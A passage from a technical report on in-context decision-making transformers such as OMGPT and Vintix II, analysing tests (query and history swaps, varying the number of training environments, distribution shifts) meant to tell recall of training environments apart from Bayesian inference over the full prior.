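The swap would not make it easier to distinguish recall from inference. Suppose the model in the earlier example recalls a stored market with a target of 11.2 instead of 11. It orders 10.2 instead of 10 before the swap and 4.2 instead of 4 afterwards. The error is 0.2 both times because the order is the target minus the stock. A model that recalls training environments therefore passes the test, as does one that infers over the full prior.

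Both formulas predict that the errors will be spread as widely after the swap as before it, or slightly less widely because orders cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues found a wider spread, so the network departs from both formulas on these contexts. The wider spread could come from unfamiliar stock levels, partial reliance on the stock implied by the history, or some remaining influence of similar stored cases. The boxplots alone cannot separate these causes.

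The test would better distinguish inference from recall with few training environments. With only 16 stored markets, the closest one would typically miss the target by about two units, so recall would be visible in the errors even without a swap.

### Queries that need the history to interpret

In the inventory problem, the model can interpret the query without the history, because a stock of 7 means the same thing in every market. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, used queries that a model can interpret only through the history. They trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer to find rewards in small mazes. Each location has a code of ten random numbers, and the codes are new in every test maze. The history records a walk through the maze. The query is the code of the model's current location, and the correct output is the best next move.

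Looking up the query in the training data would not help here, because the query's code never appeared there. In one test, the mazes were branching trees and some queries were locations the walk had not visited. The transformer still did better from these locations than two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from experience. Fang and Rajan think this is probably due to general expectations about which moves tend to be good. The model may therefore have done well from unvisited locations without inferring its location.

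Their other test used a grid of 25 squares. After seeing only a roundabout route to the reward, the model took a shorter one in over 60 per cent of simulations, compared with 2 per cent for random moves. The shortcuts often crossed squares that the model had not seen in the history, so they are difficult to explain as copies of a stored sequence of moves. But the layout of the grid was the same in every task, and only the codes and the reward's location changed. The model could have stored that one layout and used the history to match codes to squares. In the terms used here, that is recall of a training environment followed by a decision rule, so this test does not rule out recall either.

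### Two histories and two queries

The complementary test is a history swap, which keeps the query and replaces the history with one from another environment. The replacement should be a complete record of the same length, with its queries, actions and outcomes kept together, so that some environment could have produced it. In pricing, where the query is independent of the history, the swap produces an ordinary context from the second market, and the correct price is the best price for the same query in that market. Because the query is fixed, any change in price must come from the history, whereas a price difference between unrelated contexts could also come from the query.

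A history swap alone provides little evidence about memorisation, because all three hypotheses predict that the action will change. It can, however, detect a model that does not use the history. Combining the two swaps gives a two-by-two design that tests each of two histories with the same two queries.

The one-number market from the previous section shows what to expect. Its best price is αX/2, and the training set contains only markets with α = 6 and α = 10, always with X = 1. Suppose we take one long history from a new market with α = 7 and another from a new market with α = 9, and pair each with the queries 1 and 2. The table also includes a model that ignores the history and always assumes the average market, α = 8.

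| Hypothesis | α = 7, X = 1 | α = 7, X = 2 | α = 9, X = 1 | α = 9, X = 2 | Difference in query effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case lookup | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recall of training environments | 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Inference over the full prior | 3.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 9 | 1 |
| No use of the history | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The last column shows how much more the price rises with the query in the α = 9 market than in the α = 7 market. Under full inference, going from X = 1 to X = 2 raises the price by 4.5 in the first market and 3.5 in the second, a difference of 1. Recall exaggerates the difference because it treats the two markets as α = 10 and α = 6. The difference is 0 for case lookup, which ignores the change of query, and for the last model, which responds to the query in the same way in both markets. A positive number therefore means the model applies the query to something it has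 learned from the history.

Varying the stock in the inventory problem cannot provide this evidence, because three more units of stock reduce the optimal order by three in both markets. The query effect is therefore the same in both markets, even for a perfect model. For a two-by-two test of OMGPT, a pricing query or the market numbers in the inventory problem would be better.

As noted earlier, the design can separate recall from full inference only when the new environments are well away from the stored ones and the histories are long. A difference of 2 instead of 1 in the last column still looks like sensible behaviour, so the experimenter has to compare the measured difference with the value each formula predicts.

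### Replacing only the rewards

A researcher can also replace part of the history. The closest published example comes from the study of human choice. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) trained transformers from scratch to predict the next choice of simulated participants in bandit tasks. To test them, Xie kept a participant's past choices but replaced the rewards with those another participant had received at the same steps. Xie had written the rule that generated the choices and could therefore calculate how much the predictions should change.

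One task had four arms whose average payoffs drifted over 200 steps. Xie varied how much the simulated participants relied on rewards and how much they tended to repeat or avoid their last choice. When only rewards mattered, swapping the query reduced the typical probability that the true rule gave to the choice actually made to about an eighth of its previous value. The transformer's probability fell by only about 8 per cent. The logarithmic loss rose by 2.067 nats for the true rule and 0.084 nats for the transformer. In a second task, with 25 options arranged in a square, the increases were 1.504 and 0.015 nats, respectively.

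In the four-armed task, the transformer still predicted choices fairly well when given the real rewards. Its average loss was 0.463, compared with 0.356 for the true rule and 1.386 for random guessing. A simple reward-learning model had a higher loss, 0.556, but after the swap its probabilities changed much more like the true rule's. A model could therefore predict choices accurately without using the rewards as the participants did.

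The likely reason is that past choices contain much of the same information as past rewards. A participant who keeps choosing one arm has probably received high rewards from it. Networks that Xie trained without the rewards still predicted much better than chance in the four-armed task. OMGPT's initial training pool allows the similar shortcut described earlier of extending the pattern of past prices and relying less on demand.

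Xie's result does not show that OMGPT takes this shortcut. Xie's transformers learned to predict a participant's choices, while OMGPT learns the optimal action and, in the last part of its training, was also trained on histories it had generated itself. Xie also points out two limits of the reward swap. The past choices stay fixed, although different rewards would have led to different choices. The borrowed rewards also no longer match the actions beside them, so the altered history may be one that no environment would produce.

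Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models several past attempts at a programming problem, each scored by the share of tests it had passed. They then reversed the scores or replaced them with random ones. Seeing the past attempts improved results in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, but the true scores helped more than both the reversed and the random ones in only 14 of those 147. After seeing the attempts, one model was about twice as likely to reproduce one of them, and the increase was larger for the worst attempt than for the best. In *PARL* (2025), by contrast, a language-model agent playing blackjack earned an average of 0.2 with its true history, −0.12 when the rewards were random, and −0.09 with no history. A model can improve on a programming problem without the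 scores because the problem specifies the goal, whereas in a simulated market only the outcomes show which price is best. Neither result therefore transfers directly to models trained on simulated decisions.

A simulator allows a cleaner test for OMGPT. The researcher can keep the queries and prices from market A and generate new demands for them from market B. Each demand then fits its price, and market B could have produced the whole history. Suppose the query stays fixed and the best price is 1 in market A and 2 in market B. The past prices cluster around 1, but the demands show that 2 would be better. A model that infers the environment from demand should charge close to 2, while one that extends the pattern of past prices should stay close to 1. As in Xie's experiment, the researcher can calculate the Bayes-optimal decision function for the same altered history to find out how far the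 price should move.

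## Varying the number of training environments

Query and history swaps do not rule out that a network is recalling its training environments. To distinguish recall from inference over the full prior, researchers can train otherwise identical networks on different numbers of environments, K, and test each network on new ones. When K is small, they can see whether a network's output is closer to the formula for recall or the one for inference over the full prior. They can then raise K to find the point, if any, at which the network stops depending on its list of training environments.

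### Regression experiments from 2023

This design goes back to Raventós and colleagues, who compared their regression transformers with the recall formula and with ridge regression. They increased the number of training functions but kept the total amount of data fixed at 128 million sequences (500,000 training steps of 256 sequences each). That total provided two million sequences per function when there were 64 functions, but would provide only 128 per function if there were a million.

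When trained on up to about 64 functions, the network's error on those functions closely matched the recall formula's, and it could not solve new functions until it was trained on many more. For a smaller version of the network, the change came at about 2^11.5, or 2,900, training functions. Above that number, its learning curves looked like those of a network trained on an unlimited supply of functions, and training four times as long made little difference.

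Recall gives the lowest possible training loss at any finite K, so the training objective alone does not explain why the network in the 2023 experiments stopped recalling at 2,900 functions. The experiments did not establish whether the cause was limited storage or the order in which the network learned things.

### Four reference predictors for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues addressed that question with Markov chains. Each chain moves among ten states according to a table of 100 probabilities, one for each pair of current and next states. The researchers drew K tables at random, kept them fixed, and generated new sequences of up to 256 states from them throughout training. They trained a two-layer transformer with vectors of 64 numbers to predict the next state. In the main training runs, K ranged from 8 to 1,024.

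They compared its predictions with four formulas. Two of these know only the distribution from which the tables came. The simpler one counts how often each state has occurred, and the better one counts how often each state has followed the current state:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{1-Gen}}(\tau)=\frac{n_\tau+1}{n+10},\qquad \hat\pi_{\text{2-Gen}}(\tau\mid\mu)=\frac{m_{\tau\mu}+1}{n_\mu+10}$$

Here n is the length of the sequence, $n_\tau$ the number of times state τ has occurred, $n_\mu$ the number of times the current state μ has occurred, and $m_{\tau\mu}$ the number of times τ came directly after μ. Suppose state 7 makes up 15 of the last 100 states and followed the current state 8 of the 20 times it occurred. 1-Gen gives state 7 a probability of 16/110, or 0.15, while 2-Gen gives it 9/30, or 0.30.

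The other two are recall formulas, which average the entries of the K training tables, weighted by how well each table fits the sequence. In 1-Mem, fit depends only on how often each state occurs, while in 2-Mem it depends on the transitions. If the sequence clearly fits one training table, and that table's entry for moving to state 7 is 0.36, both formulas return 0.36. In this report's terms, 2-Mem is recall of training environments and 2-Gen is inference over the full prior. 1-Gen and 1-Mem correspond roughly to a seller who looks at average demand without relating each sale to its price.

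The researchers measured how closely each formula matched the network by computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) between the two sets of predictions. Half of the score came from sequences generated by training chains and half from sequences generated by new chains. The new chains are essential because 2-Mem and 2-Gen converge on the same probabilities on long sequences from a training chain.

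### What changes with K and with training time

All the networks started by approximating 1-Gen. Networks trained on few chains then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem, and never predicted new chains well. Those trained on many chains stayed near 1-Gen for a while and then switched abruptly to 2-Gen. The boundary was at about 94 chains, and near it the outcome depended on chance. Among 64 training runs with 94 chains, some networks switched to 2-Gen early and others never did.

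Gibson and colleagues explain this boundary as a race between learning 2-Gen and memorising the chains. Learning 2-Gen takes about the same time whatever K is, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Whichever method becomes useful first takes over the prediction, which weakens the training signal for the other. The researchers tested this by changing the two speeds. Slowing a key step in learning 2-Gen by a factor of ten roughly doubled the boundary. Labelling each sequence with the chain that produced it, which speeds up memorising, raised the boundary about tenfold. The boundary of 94 is therefore specific to this training process, and a different network or task could have a very different one.

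Between about 94 chains and a second, much higher boundary, the networks first learned 2-Gen and later drifted towards 2-Mem. As they drifted, their training loss kept falling while their predictions on new chains got worse. A network tested only at the end of training could therefore show recall, even if it would have shown inference halfway through. This differs from the regression result, where longer training changed little.

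The second boundary is less certain, and both estimates of it are extrapolations. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks took to go from learning 2-Gen to beating it on the training chains, which is impossible without memorising. This time grew steeply with K, and a fitted curve becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. The separate, second estimate uses the share of chains that a network memorises. That share starts to fall at about 256 chains, and a straight line through the data reaches zero at about 5,000. The boundary is probably caused by limited capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising network, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions lowered the boundary by a factor of ten.

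### How many markets OMGPT saw

Wang and colleagues describe a training algorithm that draws a new environment for every history. If they built their pool of a million samples the same way, it contains about a million environments. The last 80 rounds of training use 960 histories each, so those rounds can add at most 76,800 more.

This is far more than 7,000, but OMGPT is a much larger network than the one in the Markov-chain experiments. That smaller network could memorise nearly all of its chains when trained on up to about 256. Each chain has 90 free numbers, since the ten probabilities for leaving a state must add up to one, so the network stored about 23,000 numbers in roughly 90,000 weights. OMGPT's layers have about 9.4 million weights if they follow the usual proportions of GPT-2, the language model Wang and colleagues based it on. At the same rate, it could store around 200,000 markets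 of twelve numbers each, or a fifth of its pool. This crude comparison suggests that capacity alone does not rule out large-scale recall.

However, OMGPT had much less opportunity to memorise each market. In the first 50 rounds it processed 4.8 million histories from the pool, so each one appeared about five times. With 1,024 chains, the Markov-chain network was trained on about 125,000 different sequences from each. On the other hand, each of OMGPT's training labels gives the exact value of $\alpha^\top X/(2\beta^\top X)$ for one query, whereas a chain's probabilities can be inferred only from random transitions. Eleven such labels are normally enough to determine the best price for every possible query, and a full history contains a hundred.

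### How new is a new market?

Test markets differ from all training markets "with probability 1" whether there is one hidden parameter or twelve, but how strong this is as evidence depends heavily on the number of parameters. Suppose a market has one hidden number between 0 and 1, and training includes a million random values. A new value will almost certainly not be among them, but the nearest one will be only half a millionth away on average, so a model that recalled it would set almost exactly the right price.

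With twelve parameters, each with a range of width 1, the training markets are much sparser. Dividing each range into steps of 0.1 gives 10^12 cells, and a million training markets can occupy at most one in a million of them. Even the training market closest to a new one will typically differ from it by about 0.17 on the parameter where they differ most. Halving that distance takes 2^12, or 4,096, times as many training markets, compared with twice as many when there is only one parameter.

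However, for any single query, the best price depends only on two weighted sums of the parameters, $A=\alpha^\top X$ and $B=\beta^\top X$. Take the query whose six entries are all 1.25, the middle of their range. A then lies between 3.75 and 11.25, and B between 0.375 and 7.875. Steps of 0.1 in A and B divide this area into 5,625 cells, with an average of 178 training markets in each, so almost any new market will have nearly the same demand curve for this query as many training markets. Most of those markets will have a different demand curve from the new one on the next query, which weights the parameters differently, so a model that recalls one market has to find one that matches the new market on every query.

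Suppose a model sees a long history with prices spread evenly between 0 and 2, then sets the optimal price for the training market that best fits the sales. The table gives rough estimates of how far that price would be from the actual market's optimal price, which averages about 0.9. The estimates approximate the prior by a normal distribution with the same variance.

| Training markets | Typical price error under recall | Expected revenue lost |
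|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.15 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.2% |

For comparison, a model that ignored the history and priced for the average market would be off by about 0.26 and lose about 8 per cent. If a model fully inferred the market from the history, its error would keep shrinking as the history grew. A least-squares fit to a hundred such sales would reduce the error to about 0.02.

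Even with a million training markets, a new market in twelve dimensions is thus different enough from them that recall leaves a measurable error. But a loss of 0.2 per cent is too small to notice when comparing OMGPT's regret with that of other algorithms, so its low regret on new markets is compatible with recall.

### Evidence from decision problems

Wang and colleagues trained OMGPT on pools of 4, 16 and 100 environments. The larger the pool, the more the network's actions differed from the Bayes-optimal ones. Tests on the same pools cannot separate recall from full inference. The missing test, which would take little extra work, is to give the networks trained on 16 and 100 markets new markets from the original prior. If the network trained on 16 markets relies on recall, it should miss the best price by about 0.15.

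They also varied the number of parameters. Queries with 4, 10 and 20 entries correspond to 8, 20 and 40 hidden parameters, and more parameters make the same number of training markets cover the prior more thinly. OMGPT's lead over the other algorithms grew with the number of parameters, whereas one might expect it to shrink if OMGPT relied on recall. This is some evidence against recall, but the lead could also have grown for two other reasons. The competing algorithms get worse too, because they have to estimate 40 numbers from at most 100 sales. And A and B are sums of more terms when queries are longer, so markets differ less from the average in relative terms, and prior knowledge of that average becomes more useful. Networks with more layers did better at every query size, which fits both hypotheses, since a larger network can compute and store more.

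The Markov-chain results suggest that pricing networks may recall at low K, infer at high K, and do either in between, depending on how long they are trained. Gibson and colleagues found the same phases when they varied the network and the data, except in a network with only one layer. The boundaries between phases are unlikely to fall at the same values of K in pricing. Predicting a new chain requires only counting, whereas pricing in a new market requires estimating two sets of weights and dividing one sum by another. If a network takes longer to learn this, it has more time to memorise its training environments first, and the lower boundary could be well above 94.

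Decisions also differ from predictions because the model's actions determine what data it receives. A model may keep charging a price that reveals nothing about which market it is in, like the seller stuck at a price of 1.5 in the earlier example. Such a history would hide the difference the test is meant to detect.

### The test a pricing model would need

The networks should be identical except for K, which could rise from 4 to a million by a factor of about four each time, with one more network that gets a new market for every history. As in the regression experiments, each network should process the same total number of histories. The markets stay fixed, but the histories should always be new, so that the test separates recall of environments from case lookup. The smaller sets of markets should be subsets of the larger ones, as in the Markov-chain experiments, so that the sets do not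 differ in difficulty by chance. Past prices should be random, because those in OMGPT's own pool are close to the optimum and reveal the market.

Each value of K needs several training runs, because runs near a boundary can end differently, and each run needs tests at several points during training. These tests should give every network the same prepared histories, with widely spread prices, from both training markets and new ones. If the networks chose their own prices, each would receive different evidence.

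The researcher then computes both reference prices for every history. The recall price under squared error is

$$a_{\text{recall}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\frac{\alpha_i^\top X}{2\beta_i^\top X},\qquad w_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_s\big(D_s-\alpha_i^\top X_s+a_s\,\beta_i^\top X_s\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the demand noise, 0.2 in OMGPT's training data. Wang and colleagues print the weights with $1/\sigma^2$ in place of $1/2\sigma^2$, which counts every sale twice. This matters little after a long history from a short list of markets, but it would distort a comparison on short histories or long lists. The price under full inference is the average of the same ratio over the posterior for the whole prior. It has no simple formula, but a computer can approximate it by drawing many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a normal distribution fitted to the sales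 and discarding those outside the training ranges.

The useful measure is p, the share of recall in the mixture formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. Rearranged for prices, and with room for other errors, the formula is

$$a_{\text{network}}-a_{\text{full}}=p\,(a_{\text{recall}}-a_{\text{full}})+\text{error}$$

Fitting one p to many new markets makes the test workable even at high K. Suppose the two reference prices typically differ by 0.04 and the network has unrelated errors of about 0.05. A single market would not be informative, but a thousand would give an estimate of p with a standard error of about 0.04.

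The training markets provide a second check. Recall has an advantage there while histories are short, and in decision problems this advantage can be large. In an example from Wang and colleagues, demand is either 1 minus the price or 1 minus twice the price. A seller who knows that these are the only two possibilities has regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the usual bound for pricing grows with the square root. If a network matched recall on new markets and also learned unusually fast on training markets, its behavior would be hard to explain as anything other than recall.

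A value of p near 0 would rule out recall of the listed markets, but only tests on short histories could also rule out an estimator without a prior, such as least squares. The test also requires the list of training markets, so applying it to OMGPT would take the original million markets or the random seed used to generate them.

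## Testing outside the training distribution

Researchers can test OMGPT outside its training conditions without the list of its training markets. They can make the noise stronger or weaker, so that each sale gives less or more information. They can also draw the environment's parameters from a different range, make the run longer than any in training, or have a different policy choose the past actions. Only the change in parameters produces demand curves outside the prior. In the other three cases, a model that recalls training environments still has a suitable one to recall.

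### Stronger and weaker noise

Wang and colleagues trained OMGPT on pricing problems with a noise variance of 0.2, then tested it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At all three levels, its regret over 100 steps was lower than the comparison algorithms'. Every algorithm did worse with more noise, because estimating a demand curve takes more data when noise is higher.

The noise variance determines how far a Bayesian model should move from its prior towards the data. A model that keeps assuming 0.2 gives each sale half the proper weight when the true variance is 0.1, and one and a half times the proper weight when it is 0.3. This mistake adds little error. For a single unknown number with a normal prior, it raises the mean squared error above the best possible by at most 12.5 per cent when the true variance is 0.1 and about 4 per cent when it is 0.3. The excess eventually vanishes as the history grows.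 Since lost revenue is roughly proportional to the squared price error, regret would rise by similar percentages.

So a model that infers over the full prior should pass this test without adjusting to the new noise level. A model that recalls training environments should also pass, because after a long history the same stored market fits best regardless of the noise level. The test could have exposed a network unusually sensitive to the noise level, but it provides little evidence about recall.

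### Markets beyond the training range

For the second shift, Wang and colleagues moved the ranges of all twelve demand parameters, each of width 1, upwards by 0.1, 0.5 or 1. OMGPT's performance held with a shift of 0.1 and declined with shifts of 0.5 and 1.

Even the smallest move, 0.1, takes most markets out of the training range. Each parameter then has a 90 per cent chance of still being inside its old range, so all twelve are inside in only 28 per cent of markets. After a move of 0.5, all twelve are inside in one market in 4,096, and after a move of 1, no market has all twelve inside.

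It is tempting to read the decline as a sign of recall, since a model that had learned the general rule should be able to apply it anywhere. But the rule that training rewards includes the prior, and the prior gives no probability to markets outside the range. The one-number market from earlier, with the query at 1, shows the consequence. Its demand is α minus the price, its best price is α/2, and its prior for α is uniform between 6 and 10. Suppose that the true α is 12, and write m for the average of demand plus price over n past sales. The posterior density is then

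$$p(\alpha\mid H)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{n(m-\alpha)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\quad\text{for }6\le\alpha\le10$$

and zero everywhere else. With m close to 12, the density rises all the way to the upper edge. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the posterior mean after twenty sales is about 9.9. More data push it closer to 10 but never past it. A perfect Bayesian therefore ends up charging 5 instead of 6, and earns 5 × 7 = 35 instead of 6 × 6 = 36.

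Moving the range of α by a tenth, a half or the whole of its width, as in the OMGPT experiment, moves its upper end from 10 to 10.4, 12 or 14. In these markets, the perfect Bayesian does as follows after a long history:

| True α | Best price | Price charged | Revenue lost per step | Share of best revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.8% |
| 14 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 8.2% |

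The loss grows with the square of the distance from the edge, so it is too small to see after the smallest move but obvious after the largest. This resembles the pattern Wang and colleagues found, and it involves no recall.

Case lookup and recall of training environments also lead to a price of 5 in all three markets if training included a market with α close to 10. All three hypotheses then predict the same failure, so observing it does not favour any one of them.

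Success would be more informative. A model that charged 6 when α is 12 would be using an α that no training market had and that the prior excludes. This would count against all three hypotheses and suggest an estimator that extrapolates, such as least squares. The model could also be Bayesian with an implied prior that has no hard bounds. With a normal prior that has the same mean and variance as the uniform one, the estimate would be about 11.5 after twenty sales and would approach 12 with more. A network could learn such an estimator in training, since the two kinds of prior lead to similar prices inside the range.

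The table also shows why regret alone can mislead. When α is 12, the price is a sixth too low, but revenue falls by less than 3 per cent. Wang and colleagues plot both the regret and the distance from the optimal action, and the distance is more useful here.

### Why OMGPT's prices got worse

Wang and colleagues explain the decline by noting that the parameters determine the optimal price, so parameters outside the training range may have optimal prices that the model never encountered in training. This doesn't fit the shift they tested, because α and β both increase and the optimal price depends on their ratio. When both increase by 1, every optimal price lies between 0.37 and 1.19, which is within the range of 0.24 to 15 possible in training.

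The demand curves were outside the training distribution, so the network had to find prices in the usual range from unusual sales figures. For an average query, expected demand at a price of zero rises from 7.5 to 15, and the drop in demand per unit of price rises from about 4.1 to 11.6. Both new values are higher than any training market could produce for that query.

A perfect Bayesian would share some of the decline, losing about 1 per cent of revenue in the market at the centre of the ranges after a move of 1. In that market every α is 2 and every β is 1.55, so the best price is 2/3.1, or 0.65. After a long history with prices spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best-fitting market that the prior allows has every α at 1.5 and every β at 1.05, the upper corner of the training ranges. The Bayesian therefore charges 1.5/2.1, or 0.71.

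Recall would probably do worse here. A million random training markets would include only about two with all twelve parameters in the top third of their ranges, so none would be close to that corner. The size of the error is therefore more informative than its existence. Full inference would be enough to explain an error of about 0.07 in OMGPT's prices on such histories. A much larger error could come from recall, or from a network that behaves erratically on demand figures absent from its training data.

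### Narrower ranges inside the old ones

Wang and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake, in which the designer assumes too wide a range. For each test they picked a random interval of width 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 inside the training range and drew the parameters from that interval. Regret fell slightly for both OMGPT and the comparison algorithms, probably because narrower ranges produce fewer markets with extreme optimal prices.

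All these markets could have occurred in training, and only their frequencies change, so the correct response to any history under the training prior stays the same. A seller who knew the narrower range could set a better first price, but that advantage fades as sales accumulate. The test therefore measures how much a seller loses by starting with a prior that is too broad, and does not show whether the model recalls its training data.

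Based on both results, Wang and colleagues recommend training on a wider range of environments than one expects to meet, because a range that is too wide does little harm, while one that is too narrow leaves the model with no correct candidate. These tests do not measure one drawback of this advice, which is that the same number of training markets would be spread much more thinly. Doubling the width of all twelve ranges multiplies the volume to cover by 4,096. A model that relied on recall would then lose much more accuracy than one that infers over the full prior.

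### Runs longer than those in training

OMGPT's training histories have 100 steps. In the newsvendor problem, Wang and colleagues ran the model for 200 steps. Its orders stayed close to optimal after step 100, and its regret remained below that of the comparison algorithms.

From step 101 onwards, Wang and colleagues gave the model only the latest 100 steps, so its input was never longer than in training. But the contents of that input were unfamiliar. A full-length training history starts with the first, poorly informed decisions, whereas by step 200 the window no longer includes the model's early experiments and starts when the model already orders well.

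This matters most in the censored version, where the shop observes only sales. Wang and colleagues used it to test whether forgetting the early exploration would hurt, and found that it did not. The likely reason is that the optimal order often covers all of the demand, so the shop sees the demand in full. With evenly spread noise and a cost of 1 per missed sale, this happens with probability 1/(1+h), where h is the left-over cost. If h lies between 0.5 and 2, as in the version with goods that keep, that is between a third and two thirds of all steps. Even a window with no deliberate exploration then contains at least 33 complete observations, from which the model has to infer five unknown numbers.

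Lin and colleagues had less success, reporting that their early transformers did not perform well on longer runs or with shifted reward distributions. Their theoretical set-up marks each input item with its time step, so a longer run contains step numbers that did not appear in training. A sliding window could avoid this problem, which may explain part of the difference in results.

The 100-step window also rules out one way to distinguish recall from inference. If the history could keep growing, the error of full inference would shrink towards zero, while the error of recall would level off at the distance to the nearest stored market. With the input capped at 100 steps, both errors level off. A useful horizon test would need a growing history and a network that can handle longer inputs.

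### Histories that the model creates itself

The fourth shift happens even when nobody intends it. The behaviour policy chooses the past actions in training, but the model chooses them in use, so the distribution of histories changes even though the distributions of environments and queries stay the same.

In theory, the choice of behaviour policy should not matter, because the Bayes-optimal decision function is the same for every behaviour policy that uses only the history. But a network trained on finite data approximates that function well only on the kinds of history it was trained on. A small error early in a run produces a slightly unusual history, on which the next error may be larger.

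Lin and colleagues give a bound on the damage. Let $\pi$ be the algorithm that training teaches the network to imitate, which for a Decision-Pretrained Transformer is Thompson sampling, and let $\pi_0$ be the behaviour policy. They define the distribution ratio

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\prod_{s=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_s\mid H_s,X_s)}{\pi_0(a_s\mid H_s,X_s)}\right]$$

where the average runs over environments and over histories that $\pi$ produces. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the difference in total expected reward between the trained network and $\pi$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

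$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here n is the number of training histories, $\mathcal N$ measures how many different algorithms the network can represent, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best of these is from $\pi$, and c is a constant.

The ratio is a product over all T steps, so it can grow exponentially. Suppose a bandit has five arms and the behaviour policy picks among them at random. Once Thompson sampling has settled on one arm, it picks that arm with a probability close to 1, compared with 1/5 for the behaviour policy, so each further step multiplies the ratio by about five, and fifty steps multiply it by about 10^35. Even with a mild mismatch, where $\pi$ chooses between two arms with equal probability and $\pi_0$ with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the ratio over 100 steps is about 59.

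A bound of this size is uninformative, because the difference in reward cannot exceed 2T anyway. The network may still succeed, but this argument cannot guarantee it. For Algorithm Distillation the ratio is exactly 1, since the same algorithm produces both the histories and the labels. For other methods, Lin and colleagues suggest adding some histories from the target algorithm or a similar one. In their bandit experiment, half of the 100,000 training histories came from Thompson sampling and half from random choices. This keeps the ratio at or below 2 for a run of any length, because every history that Thompson sampling can produce is at least half as likely in the training data as under Thompson sampling. The resulting transformer performed about as well as Thompson sampling over 200 steps.

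### Training on self-generated histories

*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* applies a similar remedy to the model's own behaviour. In the mixed phase described earlier, which starts after round 50, the current model generates two thirds of the new histories and the behaviour policy generates the rest. The labels are still the optimal actions, so the model learns the right action for the situations its mistakes lead to, instead of learning to repeat those mistakes. The model has to generate new histories in every round because its behaviour keeps changing during training. Keeping a third from the behaviour policy saves time because those histories take less computation to produce.

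Training a model on its own output might also never settle, because each update changes the histories used for the next one. The paper argues that this need not happen here, because the target is the same Bayes-optimal decision function for every mixture of histories. This argument assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent that function. Training remained stable in the experiments.

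Training with self-generated histories reduced regret in every reported comparison. On linear bandits and the newsvendor problem, regret was clearly lower in every round after the fiftieth than for otherwise identical models trained without those histories. The same was true of a network with DPT's architecture on bandits with twenty arms. Each comparison used 128 new environments. Results were similar when 10, 33 or 66 per cent of the later histories came from the behaviour policy, and got worse only at 90 per cent.

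These gains do not show whether the model infers or recalls, because both kinds of model need histories that identify the environment. They are relevant to the shortcut described earlier, in which a network identifies the environment from the past actions, because that shortcut stops working on self-generated histories. One of the paper's comparisons fits this account. It trained models on bandits with three behaviour policies: the paper's own, the standard algorithm UCB, and an equal mixture of the two. UCB favours arms that could still turn out to be good and chooses from the history alone, so its actions leak nothing about the environment. All three runs ended with similar regret. On bandits, the leak seems to do no lasting harm once the model also trains on its own histories, though similar regret does not prove that the networks use the evidence in the same way.

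The argument that every behaviour policy leads to the same target assumes that the label is the optimal action. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, trained transformers without such labels. Their method uses the actions in the histories as labels and gives more weight to those that a second network estimates to be better than the policy's usual choice. The models matched Thompson sampling on bandits and were comparable to DPT in many other tests. With this method, however, changing the behaviour policy changes both the histories the network learns from and what it learns to output, so a policy shift would be harder to interpret.

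A cleaner test of the fourth shift would hold the environments fixed and use several policies to generate histories for each. It would compare the model's decisions with the Bayes-optimal decision function computed on the same history, rather than with the optimal action. A history in which all prices are nearly equal gives little information about how demand responds to price, so even perfect inference would be less accurate on it. Comparing with the optimal action would wrongly attribute that loss of accuracy to the model.

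### What "unseen" means in Vintix II

All the tests so far use small simulated problems. Polubarov and colleagues tested Vintix II, a much larger model with 928 million parameters. They trained it with the DPT method on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings, and held out 46 further tasks. The labels come from demonstrators, which are controllers that the researchers trained or took from earlier work. The demonstrators' actions are not always optimal. A score of 0 means the model did as well as random actions, and 1 means it matched the demonstrator.

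The "unseen" tasks vary widely in how much they differ from the training data. In some domains they are familiar tasks with a number changed, and in others they are new tasks. The table gives scores for runs that began with an empty history.

| Domain | What is new in the test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (simulated robots) | Gravity changed by 10 per cent; viscosity raised from 0 to 0.05 and 0.1 | 1.0 on ten robots, 0.8 on one |
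| Industrial-Benchmark (simulated plant) | Setpoints of 80 to 100, after training on 0 to 75 | 1.0 on all five |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | Five new tasks, such as closing a box | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 |
| Kinetix (two-dimensional physics) | Six new tasks | 1.0 on one, 0.0 to 0.4 on five |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | Four new tasks | −1.3, −1.0, 0.1, 0.3 |
| HumEnv (humanoid robot) | Three new poses or movements | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |

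The model also did well in conditions it had not trained on. Given 2,500 steps of demonstrations, it reached 102 per cent of the demonstrator's score on new road layouts, 92 per cent on buildings in mixed weather after training on hot and cool weather, and 78 per cent on energy management in months later than those in its training data.

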